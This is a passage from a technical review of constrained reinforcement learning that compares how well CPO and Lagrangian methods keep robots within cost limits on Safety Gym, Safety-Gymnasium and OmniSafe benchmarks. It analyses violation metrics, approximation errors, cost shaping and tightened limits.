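Achiam and colleagues used two tasks. In Circle, a robot runs around a circle of radius $r$ but should stay inside a strip along the center line. At position $(x, y)$ with velocity $v$, the reward is

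$$R = \frac{v \cdot (-y,\, x)}{1 + \left|\sqrt{x^2 + y^2} - r\right|}.$$

The numerator grows with speed around the center, and the denominator grows with distance from the circle. For the humanoid, $r$ is 10 and the strip ends 2.5 units from the center line. A humanoid running on the circle earns 10 times its speed per step. Along the edge of the strip, it earns 2.5 times its speed where the edge crosses the circle and only 0.3 times its speed at the midpoint between those crossings. The robot therefore has a strong incentive to leave the strip. But the strip is in the same place in every episode, so the policy only has to learn one boundary.

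In Gather, a robot gets a reward of 10 for each apple it collects and a cost of 1 for each bomb. The point robot's map has two apples and eight bombs, and the quadruped's has eight of each. If the quadruped falls over, it loses 10 reward and the episode ends. The researchers ran both robots on both tasks and the humanoid only on Circle. The cost limits were 5 and 10 for Circle and 0.1 and 0.2 for Gather. They used five random seeds for each point-robot task and ten for each of the others.

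The Lagrangian baseline, called primal-dual optimization in the paper, used the same trust region and line search as CPO and started with a penalty weight of zero. The researchers used a learning rate of 0.01 for the weight, which worked better than 0.001. The baseline usually met the limit by the end of training but often corrected too much or too little before then, while CPO settled quickly near the limit.

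A separate experiment with fixed penalty weights helps to explain the baseline's trouble. In Ant-Circle, the quadruped pursued reward at a very high cost when the weight was 1, and avoided cost so strictly at 5 that it never learned to earn any reward, so a suitable weight seems to lie between them. If the cost is 10 over the limit, the baseline needs 10 updates to raise its weight from 0 to 1 and 50 to reach 5, or 100 and 500 at the slower learning rate.

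For every task except Point-Gather, the 2017 curves show the shaped cost, which is the real cost plus a network's estimate of the chance that the robot will soon enter an unsafe state. CPO constrained this sum, which settled near the limit. The added term is never negative, so the real cost was at or below the plotted cost and the robots had a safety margin that the curves do not show. CPO still came close to its limits in a test without the added term, so the margin does not fully explain the good result.

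### The Safety Gym tasks

Safety Gym has three robots. Point has one actuator for turning and one for moving forward and backward. Car has two independently driven wheels, and Doggo has four legs with three controls each. Each robot has three tasks. In Goal, it moves to a series of target areas. In Button, it presses whichever button is lit, and in Push, it moves a box into a target area.

The unsafe objects differ by task. Hazards are circles on the ground that the robot can enter but should avoid. Vases are fragile objects that it should not touch, and pillars are fixed obstacles. In Button, the robot also has to avoid the wrong buttons and moving objects called gremlins. Every combination of robot and task has a level 1 version with some unsafe objects and a level 2 version with many more, which makes 18 constrained tasks. The nine level 0 tasks have no unsafe objects.

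The simulator places the objects at random at the start of every episode. The robot senses them through a simulated lidar, a ring of sensors that each respond to one kind of object nearby. The random layouts make the cost harder to predict than in Circle, where a cost critic can learn which positions are dangerous. In Safety Gym, the same position may be safe in one episode and inside a hazard in the next, so the critic has to infer the danger from the lidar readings. Random layouts also add variance to the episode cost, because some put more hazards between the robot and its goal.

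### Three metrics and a ranking rule

Ray and colleagues measured the average return, the average episode cost and the cost rate, which is the sum of all costs during training divided by the number of steps. With 1,000-step episodes, a limit of 25 corresponds to a cost rate of 0.025. Researchers had often judged safety during training by looking for cost curves with fewer or smaller spikes. The cost rate measures safety during training as a single number, but a run that oscillates widely can have the same cost rate as a steady one.

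To average over tasks, they divided each result by that of PPO, the unconstrained method, on the same task. For the return and the cost rate this is a simple ratio. For the violation it is

$$\text{normalized violation} = \frac{\max(0,\; J_c - d)}{J_c^{\text{PPO}} - d},$$

where $J_c$ is the average episode cost and $d$ is 25. A value of 0 means that the policy meets the limit, and 1 means that it exceeds the limit by as much as PPO does. If PPO has an episode cost of 100 on some task, a normalized violation of 0.5 corresponds to an episode cost of 62.5.

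Any agent that breaks the cost limit ranks below every agent that meets it, regardless of reward. Among agents that meet the limit, one ranks above another if it is better on either return or cost rate and at least as good on the other. When comparing algorithms, Ray and colleagues count the limit as met if the average violation is zero within noise.

### The results

They trained Point and Car for 10 million steps and Doggo for 100 million, with three random seeds per task. The table gives the averages over all 18 tasks at the end of training.

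| Algorithm | Normalized return | Normalized violation | Normalized cost rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO (unconstrained) | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| TRPO (unconstrained) | 1.094 | 1.132 | 1.004 |
| CPO | 0.784 | 0.593 | 0.646 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.331 | 0.018 | 0.265 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.24 | 0.026 | 0.245 |

On average, CPO removed only about 40 percent of PPO's cost above the limit, while the Lagrangian methods removed more than 97 percent. If PPO's episode cost were 100, TRPO-Lagrangian would exceed the limit by 1.4 unsafe steps per episode and CPO by about 44. Random variation around the limit could by itself explain an excess of 1.4 steps, but not one of 44.

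Over all of training, CPO's cost rate (the average cost per step) was about two and a half times that of either Lagrangian method. Part of that difference may come from Lagrangian policies that stayed well below the limit, since extra caution lowers the cost rate.

OpenAI called these results preliminary in its announcement and described the Lagrangian methods as "surprisingly better than CPO, overturning a previous result in the field". Each task had only three seeds, so the result for any one task is uncertain. The averages are more reliable because each combines 54 runs and the gap between CPO and the Lagrangian methods is large for every robot at both levels.

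| Tasks | CPO violation | CPO return | TRPO violation | TRPO-Lagrangian violation | TRPO-Lagrangian return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point | 0.353 | 1.005 | 0.975 | 0.014 | 0.565 |
| Car | 0.361 | 0.794 | 0.909 | 0.022 | 0.374 |
| Doggo | 1.065 | 0.552 | 1.513 | 0.019 | 0.054 |
| Level 1 | 0.757 | 0.946 | 1.225 | 0.024 | 0.509 |
| Level 2 | 0.428 | 0.621 | 1.04 | 0.013 | 0.153 |

Doggo accounts for 60 percent of CPO's total violation. Without it, CPO's average violation would be 0.357, still about 20 times TRPO-Lagrangian's on the same tasks.

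CPO's value of 1.065 on Doggo means that its excess over the cost limit was, on average, 6.5 percent larger than that of PPO, which ignores cost. But CPO is a constrained form of TRPO, so TRPO is a better baseline for judging the constraint's effect, and TRPO's violation on Doggo was 1.513. By that comparison, the constraint removed about 30 percent of the excess on Doggo, 60 percent on Car and 64 percent on Point.

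Averaging ratios can also exaggerate a failure. If PPO's episode cost is 35 on one task and CPO's is 60, PPO exceeds the limit by only 10 and CPO by 35, so the normalized violation is 3.5. If one of Doggo's six tasks were like this, the average would be 1.065 even if CPO's normalized violation on the other five were 0.58.

Violation is lower at level 2 for a similar reason. PPO's cost is much higher there, so the same excess gives a smaller ratio. If PPO's episode cost were 60 at level 1 and 200 at level 2, the violations in the table would correspond to excesses of about 26 and 75 unsafe steps. CPO may therefore have missed the limit by more on the denser tasks, even though its score is better.

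### Whether the extra reward excuses CPO

CPO's average return was more than twice that of either Lagrangian method, but under the ranking rule a higher return can't make up for exceeding the cost limit. A designer who sets the limit at 25 has already chosen the balance between reward and cost. If a cost of 70 were acceptable, the designer would have set the limit at 70, and the Lagrangian methods could also have used the extra allowance to earn more reward.

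The rule looks sensible on the Point tasks. TRPO-Lagrangian kept close to the limit and still earned 0.565 of PPO's return, so it found a useful policy within the limit. CPO had a return of 1.005 but a violation of 0.353.

On Doggo, the rule favors a policy that achieves almost nothing. TRPO-Lagrangian earned 0.054 of PPO's return and PPO-Lagrangian earned 0.0, although Doggo can learn to walk well without a constraint. Ray and colleagues concluded that none of the constrained algorithms learned safe locomotion well. The Doggo results compare a robot that earns reward unsafely with one that meets the limit but hardly performs its task. A method can easily meet the limit by giving up reward, so CPO's failure on Doggo is weaker evidence for the Lagrangian methods than its failure on Point and Car.

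### What changed between the two experiments

| | 2017 | 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Constrained tasks | 5 | 18 |
| Unsafe areas | Fixed strip in Circle, bombs in Gather | Random layout in every episode |
| Cost that CPO constrained | Real cost plus predicted danger, except in Point-Gather | Real cost only |
| Cost limit | 0.1 to 10 | 25 |
| Hidden layers of the policy network | 64 and 32 units | 256 and 256 units |
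| Steps per update | 50,000 or 100,000 | 30,000 or 60,000 |
| Seeds per task | 5 or 10 | 3 |
| Lagrangian baselines | One, with CPO's trust region | TRPO-Lagrangian and PPO-Lagrangian |
| Tuning | Most settings shared by all algorithms | By hand for each class of algorithm |

Ray and colleagues left out the learned predictor of danger, so CPO lacked the safety margin it had in 2017. This probably made the violations worse, but it is unlikely to explain all of them, since CPO nearly met its limits without the predictor on the earlier tasks. The predictor may matter more in Safety Gym, where the real cost changes from 0 to 1 only when the robot touches something.

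The baselines also changed, but better baselines can explain only why the Lagrangian methods improved. Achiam reports in his thesis that, on the level 2 Goal task for Doggo, raising the learning rate for the penalty weight made the cost oscillations smaller and shorter until they disappeared, although high rates also reduced the reward. The 2017 baseline was tried with only two learning rates, so it may have been far from its best. Ray and colleagues warned that their hand-tuning did not show the best possible performance of any method, so CPO could also have improved with more tuning. However, tuning would have to account for a large gap, and CPO should not need much of it, since its main advantage was that it had no penalty learning rate to set.

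The larger network and smaller batches would make CPO's cost gradient noisier, and each cost estimate came from fewer episodes than on most of the 2017 tasks. These changes are consistent with the selection effect, in which the solver favors steps whose cost the batch underestimates. The tasks were also harder, however, so the comparison does not show how much each change contributed.

*Constrained Proximal Policy Optimization* (2023) provides some evidence that CPO's failure did not depend on the new tasks. It compares CPO with PPO-Lagrangian and TRPO-Lagrangian on three Safety Gym tasks, with six seeds, and two Circle tasks, with four seeds. The paper reports that CPO failed to meet the cost limit in "all four tasks". Since it lists five, CPO must have failed on at least one Circle task. The Lagrangian methods were too cautious on the point robot's Circle task and slow to meet the limit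 on the quadruped's.

These results match the 2017 findings on the Lagrangian methods and the 2019 findings on CPO. They suggest that CPO can fail even on the older kind of task, so random layouts and lidar are not the only cause. But there were few seeds, and differences in code or settings from the original experiment could also explain the failure. A cleaner test would run the 2019 CPO code on the 2017 tasks, add the danger predictor back, and then restore the old network and batch sizes one at a time.

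### The explanation from approximation error

Ray and colleagues attributed the violations to approximation error, but they did not test this explanation by changing one approximation at a time. *Constrained Proximal Policy Optimization* gives the same explanation and cites their report, so it adds another observation of the violations but no independent evidence for their cause.

TRPO-Lagrangian is the most informative comparison because it also estimates costs from samples and takes approximate trust-region steps, so approximation errors alone do not prevent a method from meeting the limit. The main difference is that CPO recomputes its penalty weight at every update, while TRPO-Lagrangian carries its weight over from one update to the next. The 2019 result is therefore good evidence that CPO's way of setting the weight is vulnerable to the errors in these tasks, but it does not show whether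 those errors come from the critic, the samples or the old policy's states.

In his 2021 thesis, Achiam made the explanation more specific. He wrote that the results indicated that CPO had constrained the surrogate cost correctly, and surmised that the surrogate was wrong. If so, the line search worked, and linearization and the approximate solution for $H^{-1}b$ are unlikely to be the main causes of the cost violations. The remaining possible causes would be errors in the critic, the samples and the state distribution.

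A policy can far exceed the cost limit even when every update satisfies the surrogate constraint. In the earlier noise example, with the larger network and smaller batch, each update had a predicted cost of 25, which met the limit, but the episode cost settled at 53. Every new batch would therefore show a violation.

If a recovery step started so far above the limit that one update could not reach it, the surrogate cost would still be above the limit after the update. The published plots show return, episode cost and cost rate, which cannot distinguish this case from one where the surrogate cost meets the limit but the measured cost does not. A log of the surrogate cost at each accepted step would distinguish them, and would also show how much of each predicted fall appeared in the next batch.

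### Lagrangian methods during training

Achiam and colleagues had objected to their baseline's behavior during training, and the 2019 ranking does not contradict that objection. Achiam later saw the same problem in a majority of Safety Gym's tasks, where the basic Lagrangian method's cost oscillated or overshot and was slow to settle. His agent used PPO and a network with memory, so it differed from the agents in the 2019 benchmark, but it updated the penalty weight with the standard rule.

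More recent papers also report problems with Lagrangian methods, which learn a penalty weight. *CSPO* (Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon, 2026) describes delayed correction, oscillation and long periods of violation as common in these methods. In the experiments of *SteinGate* (2026), both PPO-Lagrangian and TRPO-Lagrangian stayed above the cost limit for sustained periods. Their near-zero violations in 2019 may have depended on the tasks and the tuning, as CPO's success did in 2017.

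## Safety-Gymnasium and OmniSafe: a smaller gap, and results that depend on the task

Most recent papers on CPO use tasks from *Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) instead of OpenAI's software, and often use algorithms from OmniSafe. There, CPO still exceeds its cost limit when a robot has to steer around hazards, though by less than in OpenAI's 2019 experiments. When the only constraint is on speed, CPO usually stays within the limit.

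### Tasks from one library, algorithms from another

Safety-Gymnasium includes Safety Gym's navigation tasks, such as Goal, Button and Push, and adds new ones. In its velocity tasks, a running robot earns reward for moving forward and incurs a cost whenever it exceeds a speed limit. *SB-TRPO* (Kanwar, Wagner and Ong, 2026) describes the velocity tasks as tests of keeping to a speed limit rather than avoiding obstacles.

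OmniSafe supplies the algorithms. Its results cover 20, four of which ignore cost. Safety Gym came with only three safe-learning methods, according to *GUARD* (Zhao, Sun and colleagues, 2023), another benchmark built on Safety Gym.

### The results at a limit of 25

OmniSafe's developers trained each algorithm for 10 million steps on six velocity tasks and eight navigation tasks. The navigation tasks are Goal and Button for the Point and Car robots, at levels 1 and 2. The table compares CPO with three methods that learn a penalty weight. The last of these uses the PID rule described earlier.

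| | CPO | TRPO-Lagrangian | PPO-Lagrangian | TRPO with PID-controlled penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Velocity tasks under the limit | 6 of 6 | 5 of 6 | 5 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
| Average episode cost, velocity | 12.1 | 22.8 | 12.8 | 13.8 |
| Navigation tasks under the limit | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 3 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Average episode cost, navigation | 40.1 | 28.7 | 32.6 | 24.0 |
| Normalized violation, navigation | 0.16 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
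| Return relative to PPO, navigation | 0.27 | 0.28 | 0.16 | 0.22 |

The last two rows apply the 2019 formulas to OmniSafe's averages.

CPO exceeded the cost limit on all eight navigation tasks, which is unlikely to be due to chance. If its cost were equally likely to land above or below the limit on each task, this would happen only once in 256 tries. TRPO-Lagrangian exceeded the limit on six of the eight tasks, and under the same assumption it would do so on six or more about one time in seven. On three of those six tasks, it was over the limit by less than two unsafe steps per episode.

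CPO did not have the highest cost on every task, however. On the level 2 Goal task for Car, its cost was 32.7, compared with 40.0 for TRPO-Lagrangian. On the level 1 Button task for Car, it was 37.9, compared with 55.5 for PPO-Lagrangian.

The velocity counts are also easy to misread. TRPO-Lagrangian's one failure was on the humanoid, with a cost of 59.6 and a spread of 117.4. Five runs would give these figures if four had a cost of about 1 and the fifth had a cost of about 294, so a single bad run could explain the failure. CPO succeeded without controlling cost precisely. Its average velocity cost was about half the limit, and its cost on the humanoid was only 0.18. In a count of tasks under the limit, the humanoid result counts as a full success, although the robot used almost none of its allowed cost.

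The level 1 Goal tasks, PointGoal1 and CarGoal1, are the navigation tasks on which the constrained methods earned substantial reward.

| | PointGoal1 return | PointGoal1 cost | CarGoal1 return | CarGoal1 cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRPO (unconstrained) | 27.2 ± 0.4 | 45.9 ± 11.3 | 36.6 ± 0.2 | 55.6 ± 12.7 |
| CPO | 20.5 ± 1.4 | 28.8 ± 7.8 | 25.5 ± 2.7 | 43.3 ± 14.4 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 18.5 ± 3.8 | 23.0 ± 8.5 | 27.0 ± 1.8 | 26.8 ± 5.6 |
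| PPO-Lagrangian | 13.0 ± 7.0 | 25.8 ± 35.0 | 13.3 ± 9.3 | 21.7 ± 32.1 |
| TRPO with PID-controlled penalty | 19.2 ± 3.9 | 21.4 ± 7.0 | 25.5 ± 1.3 | 28.9 ± 7.7 |

On PointGoal1, CPO's average cost exceeded the limit by about half its spread, and CPO earned slightly more reward than TRPO-Lagrangian, so the two results are hard to tell apart. On CarGoal1, TRPO-Lagrangian earned more reward than CPO at a much lower cost. PPO-Lagrangian's spread in cost is larger than its average on both tasks, so an average close to the limit of 25 does not mean a typical run was close to it.

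### Why a speed limit may be easier to keep

In a velocity task, the cost depends only on the robot's speed, which the robot controls at every step. The speed limit is the same everywhere and in every episode. The cost follows the action almost immediately, so the cost critic has much less to predict than in a navigation task.

A robot can also keep a safety margin under a speed limit without slowing down much. Suppose the limit is 3 and the robot's speed varies from step to step with a standard deviation of 0.2. At an average speed of 2.6, the robot breaks the limit on about 23 steps per 1,000. At 2.5, it breaks it on about 6. Slowing down by 4 percent therefore cuts its cost by almost three quarters. A navigating robot has to learn which routes are dangerous before it can make a similar reduction.

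The surrogate cost is estimated on the old policy's states. A robot that runs slightly slower probably passes through much the same states as before, so the estimate would lose little accuracy. It may be less accurate for a robot that takes a new route around hazards, since the states it visits may change more.

Results on a simple braking problem fit this explanation. Hao, Liu and Xu (2026), in *Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees*, trained policies to stop a car before it hits a stationary obstacle. The state consists of the car's speed and its distance from the obstacle, and the only action is how hard to brake. CPO avoided a collision from all 15 starting states, while PPO-Lagrangian and two other methods each failed from at least one. However, CPO braked inefficiently, and its task score was on average 39 percent worse than the optimum.

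None of these experiments isolates the property that makes a task easy. CPO does not always succeed on velocity tasks either. On Hopper, a one-legged robot, Belouadah and colleagues measured a cost of 28.1 for CPO, while OmniSafe's table gives 13.4.

### What changed since 2019

In the 2019 benchmark, CPO's normalized violation averaged 0.36 over the Point and Car tasks, and its return was 0.90 of PPO's. In OmniSafe's results, the violation is 0.16 and the return is 0.27 of PPO's. CPO's excess cost in OmniSafe is about 84 percent lower than that of TRPO, the same algorithm without the constraint. In 2019, it was 60 percent lower on Car and 64 percent lower on Point. The two sets of tasks differ because OmniSafe's table leaves out Push.

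CPO's return fell even more than its violation did. It broke the limit both in 2019 and in OmniSafe, but in 2019 it earned about twice as much as TRPO-Lagrangian on these robots, and in OmniSafe it earned no more than TRPO-Lagrangian. Whatever reduced the violation also took away most of CPO's reward, especially on the Button tasks and the level 2 tasks, where it earned less than a fifth of PPO's return.

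The tasks may be part of the reason. *SafeDreamer* (2023) describes Safety-Gymnasium as built on the Gymnasium interface and the MuJoCo physics engine. Small differences in the robots, the physics or the placement of hazards could change how often a robot incurs a cost and how much reward it loses by avoiding costs.

Batch size and network size also differ, with opposite effects. OmniSafe's default batch has 20,000 steps, while Ray and colleagues used 30,000 for Point and Car, so OmniSafe's estimates should be noisier. But Belouadah and colleagues list policy networks with two layers of 64 units for their OmniSafe runs, while the 2019 networks had two layers of 256. The smaller network has roughly 10,000 parameters on these tasks, or about half a parameter per step, compared with at least two in 2019. In the earlier example of noisy gradients, that difference would cut the unintended rise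 in episode cost per update from 8.0 to 4.8. If OmniSafe's developers used the smaller network for their table, the selection effect should be weaker there than in 2019.

Implementations of the same algorithm can give very different returns. OmniSafe compares its unconstrained algorithms with those in two general libraries, Tianshou and Stable-Baselines3. PPO's return on the swimming robot was 113 in OmniSafe, 38 in Tianshou and 274 in Stable-Baselines3. TRPO's returns on HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner, were 3,313, 4,256 and 7,185, in the same order. CPO has more parts that can differ between implementations, and the mismatched cost units in OmniSafe's version could make it alternate between raising reward and cutting cost.

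Nobody seems to have changed these factors one at a time. A good first experiment would be to run the 2019 CPO code on the Safety-Gymnasium tasks, and then to run OmniSafe's code with the 2019 network and batch sizes.

### Measures other than the average cost

An average cost, like the cost rate of the 2019 benchmark, can hide how a policy misses its limit.

Belouadah and colleagues measure violations over the course of training. Violation frequency is the share of epochs, after the first 30 percent of training, in which the average episode cost exceeds the limit. Time to safety is the number of epochs from the start of a violation until the cost is back under the limit. Reward preservation is the return after the recovery divided by the return before it.

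These measures could help separate the explanations for CPO's behavior. If its cost only scattered randomly around the limit, about half the epochs would be over the limit and a violation would last two epochs on average. In the earlier example of a delayed cost average, the cost is also over the limit half the time, but each violation lasts three updates. Time to safety can therefore separate these two cases, even though their violation frequency is about the same. If a one-sided prediction error held the cost at 41, nearly every epoch would be a violation and the policy would rarely recover.

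However, Belouadah and colleagues' table of recovery results does not include CPO. In that table, PPO-Lagrangian took an average of 7.1 epochs to recover on the Goal task for Point and 11.8 on the Button task for Car. At 20,000 steps per epoch, those averages are about 140,000 and 240,000 steps of unsafe training per violation. The same researchers trained CPO on the same tasks, so calculating its recovery times would take little extra work.

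Hao and colleagues instead report the share of episodes that violate the constraint during the last tenth of training. On the Goal task, CPO's rate was 50.2 percent for Point and 46.9 percent for Car. These numbers are hard to interpret because they do not state the cost limit or what makes an episode count as a violation. Suppose a violation means an episode cost above the limit. A policy whose average cost is exactly at the limit, with episode costs spread evenly on both sides, would then have a rate of 50 percent and still fully meet the constraint that CPO is designed to enforce.

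The average cost can also exceed the limit when few episodes do. In the earlier example of a lopsided cost distribution, the average of 30 is above the limit of 25, but only 10 percent of episodes exceed that limit. A method can therefore look good on violation rate and bad on expected cost, or the reverse.

The rates also vary widely between robots. On the Goal task for the four-legged Doggo, CPO had a violation rate of only 4.8 percent and the highest average return of the eight safe-learning methods compared. In 2019, Doggo had been CPO's worst robot by far.

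### A cost limit of zero

Kanwar and colleagues argue that no amount of catastrophic failure is acceptable, so they set the cost limit to 0. They trained 11 earlier methods and their own for 20 million steps on eight tasks, mostly at level 2, using algorithms from SafePO, another library from the group behind Safety-Gymnasium. They measured the safety probability, the share of episodes without any cost, and the safe reward, which counts the return of any episode with a cost as zero.

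CPO had a lower average cost than both TRPO-Lagrangian and PPO-Lagrangian on all eight tasks, the reverse of the 2019 ranking. On the level 2 Goal task for Point, for example, CPO's cost was 9.3, against 17 for TRPO-Lagrangian and 42 for PPO-Lagrangian. But its average return was negative on six of the eight tasks. The Goal tasks add extra reward when the robot moves toward the goal and subtract reward when it moves away, so a negative return can mean that the robot mostly stayed away from the goal.

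When the cost limit is zero, a policy can never be under it, because average cost cannot be negative. CPO therefore has no slack to use for raising reward, and it takes a recovery step whenever one update cannot bring the predicted cost to zero. Kanwar and colleagues measured the angle between CPO's updates and the reward gradient and found that it was mostly around or above 90 degrees, so the updates did little to raise reward. They concluded that CPO is in recovery for much of its training. Even after CPO finds a policy with zero cost, the constraint rules out almost every way of earning more reward, because the cost would have to rise first.

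In these results, CPO's recovery steps lower the cost effectively, so the estimated cost gradient must point in a useful direction much of the time. The violations at a limit of 25 are more likely to come from errors in estimating how much a gain in reward will raise the cost.

The same experiment gives a rough check on how noisy the cost is. On the level 2 Goal task for Point, 86 percent of CPO's episodes had no cost, yet the average cost was 9.3. The other 14 percent therefore averaged about 66, which implies a standard deviation of at least 23 over all episodes. The earlier calculations of the noise in the constraint gap assumed 30 for a policy at a limit of 25, which looks reasonable. A robot that usually avoids hazards but sometimes gets stuck in one would produce these rare, high-cost episodes.

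### One task in different papers

PointGoal1 is one of the most common test tasks, so it gives an idea of how much CPO's results vary between papers. Belouadah et al. and Hao et al. call their task PointGoal without naming a level, but the returns fit level 1, since CPO earned only 2.5 at level 2 in OmniSafe's results. The same reasoning applies to CarGoal in Belouadah et al.

| Source | PointGoal return | PointGoal safety result | CarGoal return | CarGoal safety result |
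|---|---|---|---|---|
| OmniSafe | 20.5 ± 1.4 | Cost 28.8 ± 7.8 | 25.5 ± 2.7 | Cost 43.3 ± 14.4 |
| Belouadah and colleagues | 22.6 ± 0.4 | Cost 26.9 ± 0.6 | 26.7 ± 0.8 | Cost 27.4 ± 0.6 |
| Hao and colleagues | 22.4 ± 0.4 | 50.2% of episodes violate | 12.7 ± 0.5 | 46.9% of episodes violate |

On PointGoal, the three returns are within about 10 percent of one another, and the two costs are 8 and 15 percent over the limit. The same kind of policy could easily produce both the violation rate and the cost in Belouadah and colleagues' paper, though a reader who saw only the first might think that CPO failed badly, and one who saw only the second that it almost succeeded.

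The results for Car differ much more. Belouadah and colleagues also ran OmniSafe's CPO for the same number of steps and with the same batch size, but got a cost of 27.4 instead of 43.3. Their averaging method could explain some of the difference. They report an interquartile mean over the last 100 epochs, which drops the highest and lowest quarters of the results before averaging. If CPO's cost oscillates, 100 epochs cover many cycles, while a test of the final policy measures only one point in a cycle. Different library versions could also contribute.

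CPO exceeds the cost limit in both sets of results, but the size of the violation is less consistent. A new method that beats CPO by 15 unsafe steps per episode in one paper might beat it by only 2 in another.

Some papers make comparisons harder by changing the task or the training. *SafeDreamer* uses a modified state representation and different cameras. Kanwar and colleagues warn that such changes make it impossible to compare raw scores between papers, and they use only the standard tasks. *Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Hazra, Dasgupta and Dey, 2025) takes its baselines from OmniSafe but lists 5,000 steps per epoch, a quarter of OmniSafe's default, so each update uses only five navigation episodes. With the standard deviation of 30 assumed earlier, the standard error of the measured cost would be about 13, more than half the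 limit. The paper shows CPO's results only as curves and attributes its weakness to approximation errors, without testing which errors are responsible.

### What the comparisons suggest about causes

Zhao and colleagues built the GUARD benchmark so that its algorithms all use the same TRPO update, the same network of two 64-unit layers and the same training procedure. Differences in safety should then come mainly from how each algorithm handles the constraint.

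OmniSafe's results also include PCPO, a close relative of CPO that takes a reward step first and then moves the policy back to the linearized cost limit. Like CPO, it recomputes its correction at every update and keeps no record of past violations. PCPO's average navigation cost was 42.8, close to CPO's 40.1, and it too was under the limit on all six velocity tasks. The TRPO and PPO methods with a learned penalty weight had average navigation costs between 24.0 and 33.4.

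This pattern supports the view that a method without a memory of past violations cannot correct a persistent error in its predicted cost. CUP, the method of Yang and colleagues, has such a memory in its learned penalty weight, but its average navigation cost was still 78.6, the highest of all the constrained methods in OmniSafe's table. A faulty prediction or a poorly tuned weight can outweigh the benefit of the memory.

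Kanwar and colleagues also tested whether critic bias causes CPO's violations by removing the critics, so that CPO estimated advantages from the observed rewards and costs alone. They found no clear effect on its results. If critic bias were the main cause, CPO's cost should have fallen, unless the extra noise in the estimates canceled the gain. Critics can still do harm in a closely related algorithm, since adding them to Kanwar and colleagues' own method raised the average cost from 15 to 36 on the Button task for Point and from 16 to 38 on the Goal task for Car.

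The test used a cost limit of zero, though, where CPO mostly needs to know which direction lowers the cost. At a limit of 25, it also needs to know how much the cost will change, and a critic that gets the direction right may not estimate the size well enough.

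## Shaped costs and tightened limits

A designer can allow for CPO's errors without knowing their cause by giving the algorithm a stricter target than the real one. Cost shaping adds a non-negative term to the cost, making the constrained total an upper bound on the real cost. Limit tightening lowers the limit on the original cost. Neither method changes CPO's update rule, so experiments with either one also indicate how large the errors are.

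### A learned warning of danger

Achiam and colleagues expected approximation errors and built a margin into the 2017 algorithm. They constrained

$$C^{+} = C + \alpha\,\Delta,$$

where $\Delta$ is the probability that the robot will enter an unsafe state within the next $T$ steps. A network with a single hidden layer of 32 units estimated this probability, and they updated it at every iteration. The horizon $T$ was 5 steps for the point robot's Circle task and 20 steps for the quadruped and the humanoid. The weight $\alpha$ was 1 on the Circle tasks and 0.01 on Ant-Gather. Point-Gather had no added term, because its episodes lasted only 15 steps.

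If the predictor is accurate and visits to the unsafe area are more than $T$ steps apart, the predictions made outside that area add up to an average of $T$ per visit, because $T$ steps come before each entry. With $T = 20$ and visits of 20 steps, each visit has a real cost of 20 and a shaped cost of at least 40. A policy that just meets the shaped limit would then have a real cost of at most half the limit.

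The same calculation may explain the small weight on Ant-Gather, where each bomb costs 1 and the limit is 0.2. With a weight of 1, a bomb would have a shaped cost of 21, and the quadruped could collect only about one bomb in 105 episodes. With a weight of 0.01, the shaped cost is 1.2, which allows about one bomb in six episodes, compared with one in five without shaping.

The added term also smooths the cost. When the cost is only 0 or 1, training relies on the critic to anticipate danger, especially at $\lambda = 0.5$. With shaping, an action that raises the predicted chance of entry from 0.2 to 0.6 raises the cost by 0.4 almost at once. Near misses also get a cost, which gives the critic many more examples of danger to learn from. However, the predictor, like the critic, learns from past behavior and can miss a hazard that the robot has not yet entered.

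Achiam and colleagues ran CPO with and without the added term and compared the real cost. The term generally improved compliance and almost completely made up for the approximation errors. But CPO nearly met the limit without it, so the errors were small on those tasks. The ablation therefore doesn't show whether shaping could offset an excess as large as the one in Safety Gym.

It also doesn't separate the margin from the smoothing. Tightening the limit while keeping the original cost would give a margin without smoothing. To get smoothing without a margin, a researcher could use a result from the appendix of the 2017 paper, which shows that adding $\gamma f(s') - f(s)$ to the cost of each step, for any function $f$ of the state, changes the total discounted cost by a constant that does not depend on the policy. If $f$ is the predicted danger, the added term raises the cost when danger rises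 and lowers it when danger falls. This gives the critic an early signal without making the constraint stricter, once the limit is adjusted for the constant.

### Limits below zero

In *AutoCost*, He, Zhao and Liu (2023) first tried lowering the cost limit in CPO and PPO-Lagrangian to get policies that never violate a constraint. They used Safety Gym robots, but with a graded cost for hazards. A robot inside a hazard of radius $R$, at distance $x$ from its center, incurs a cost of $R - x$ for that step, so the cost is almost zero near the edge. Their limits are therefore not comparable with the usual limit of 25 unsafe steps per episode.

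With a limit of 0.5, the average episode cost of both methods fell to 0.5. With a limit of 0, both kept violating the constraint even after training had converged. This is partly because episodes with costs below 0.5 can offset those above it, but no episode can have a cost below 0.

He and his colleagues then set the limit below zero, which no policy can satisfy. CPO came close to zero violations at a limit of $-0.1$ and reached zero at $-1.0$, but its reward dropped sharply. PPO-Lagrangian behaved much as it had at a limit of zero.

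The constraint gap $c$ explains CPO's response. With a limit of 0, a batch without violations gives $c = 0$, and CPO can resume improving reward as long as the predicted cost does not rise. If the prediction is wrong, violations return. With a limit of $-1$, $c$ is at least 1 at every update, so each update still aims to reduce a cost that may already be zero. CPO takes more and more recovery steps, because a safer policy leaves less cost for one update to remove.

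Recovery steps also don't get shorter as the policy improves. When the cost gradient is nearly zero and consists mostly of noise, the solver still changes the policy as much as the trust region allows, in an almost random direction. This may explain part of the large loss of reward, although He and colleagues did not test it. They attribute the loss to CPO optimizing only for the constraint when the limit is negative.

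In PPO-Lagrangian, the limit is a constant, so it drops out of the policy gradient and affects the policy only through the penalty weight. With a limit of zero, the weight can never fall, because the cost is never below the limit. Lowering the limit to $-1$ only makes the weight rise faster, by an extra 0.01 per update if its learning rate is 0.01. That difference could become large over a long enough run or with a higher learning rate.

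### A cost found by evolution

He and colleagues next tried to design a better cost by hand. One version assigned a cost to every step that took the robot closer to the nearest hazard, in proportion to the distance covered. CPO quickly stopped violating the constraint but lost much of its reward, while PPO-Lagrangian got close to zero violations with satisfactory reward. In another version, each such step had a cost of 1. Both methods became safe or nearly safe but earned very poor reward, because it is hard to cross a cluttered map without ever moving toward a hazard.

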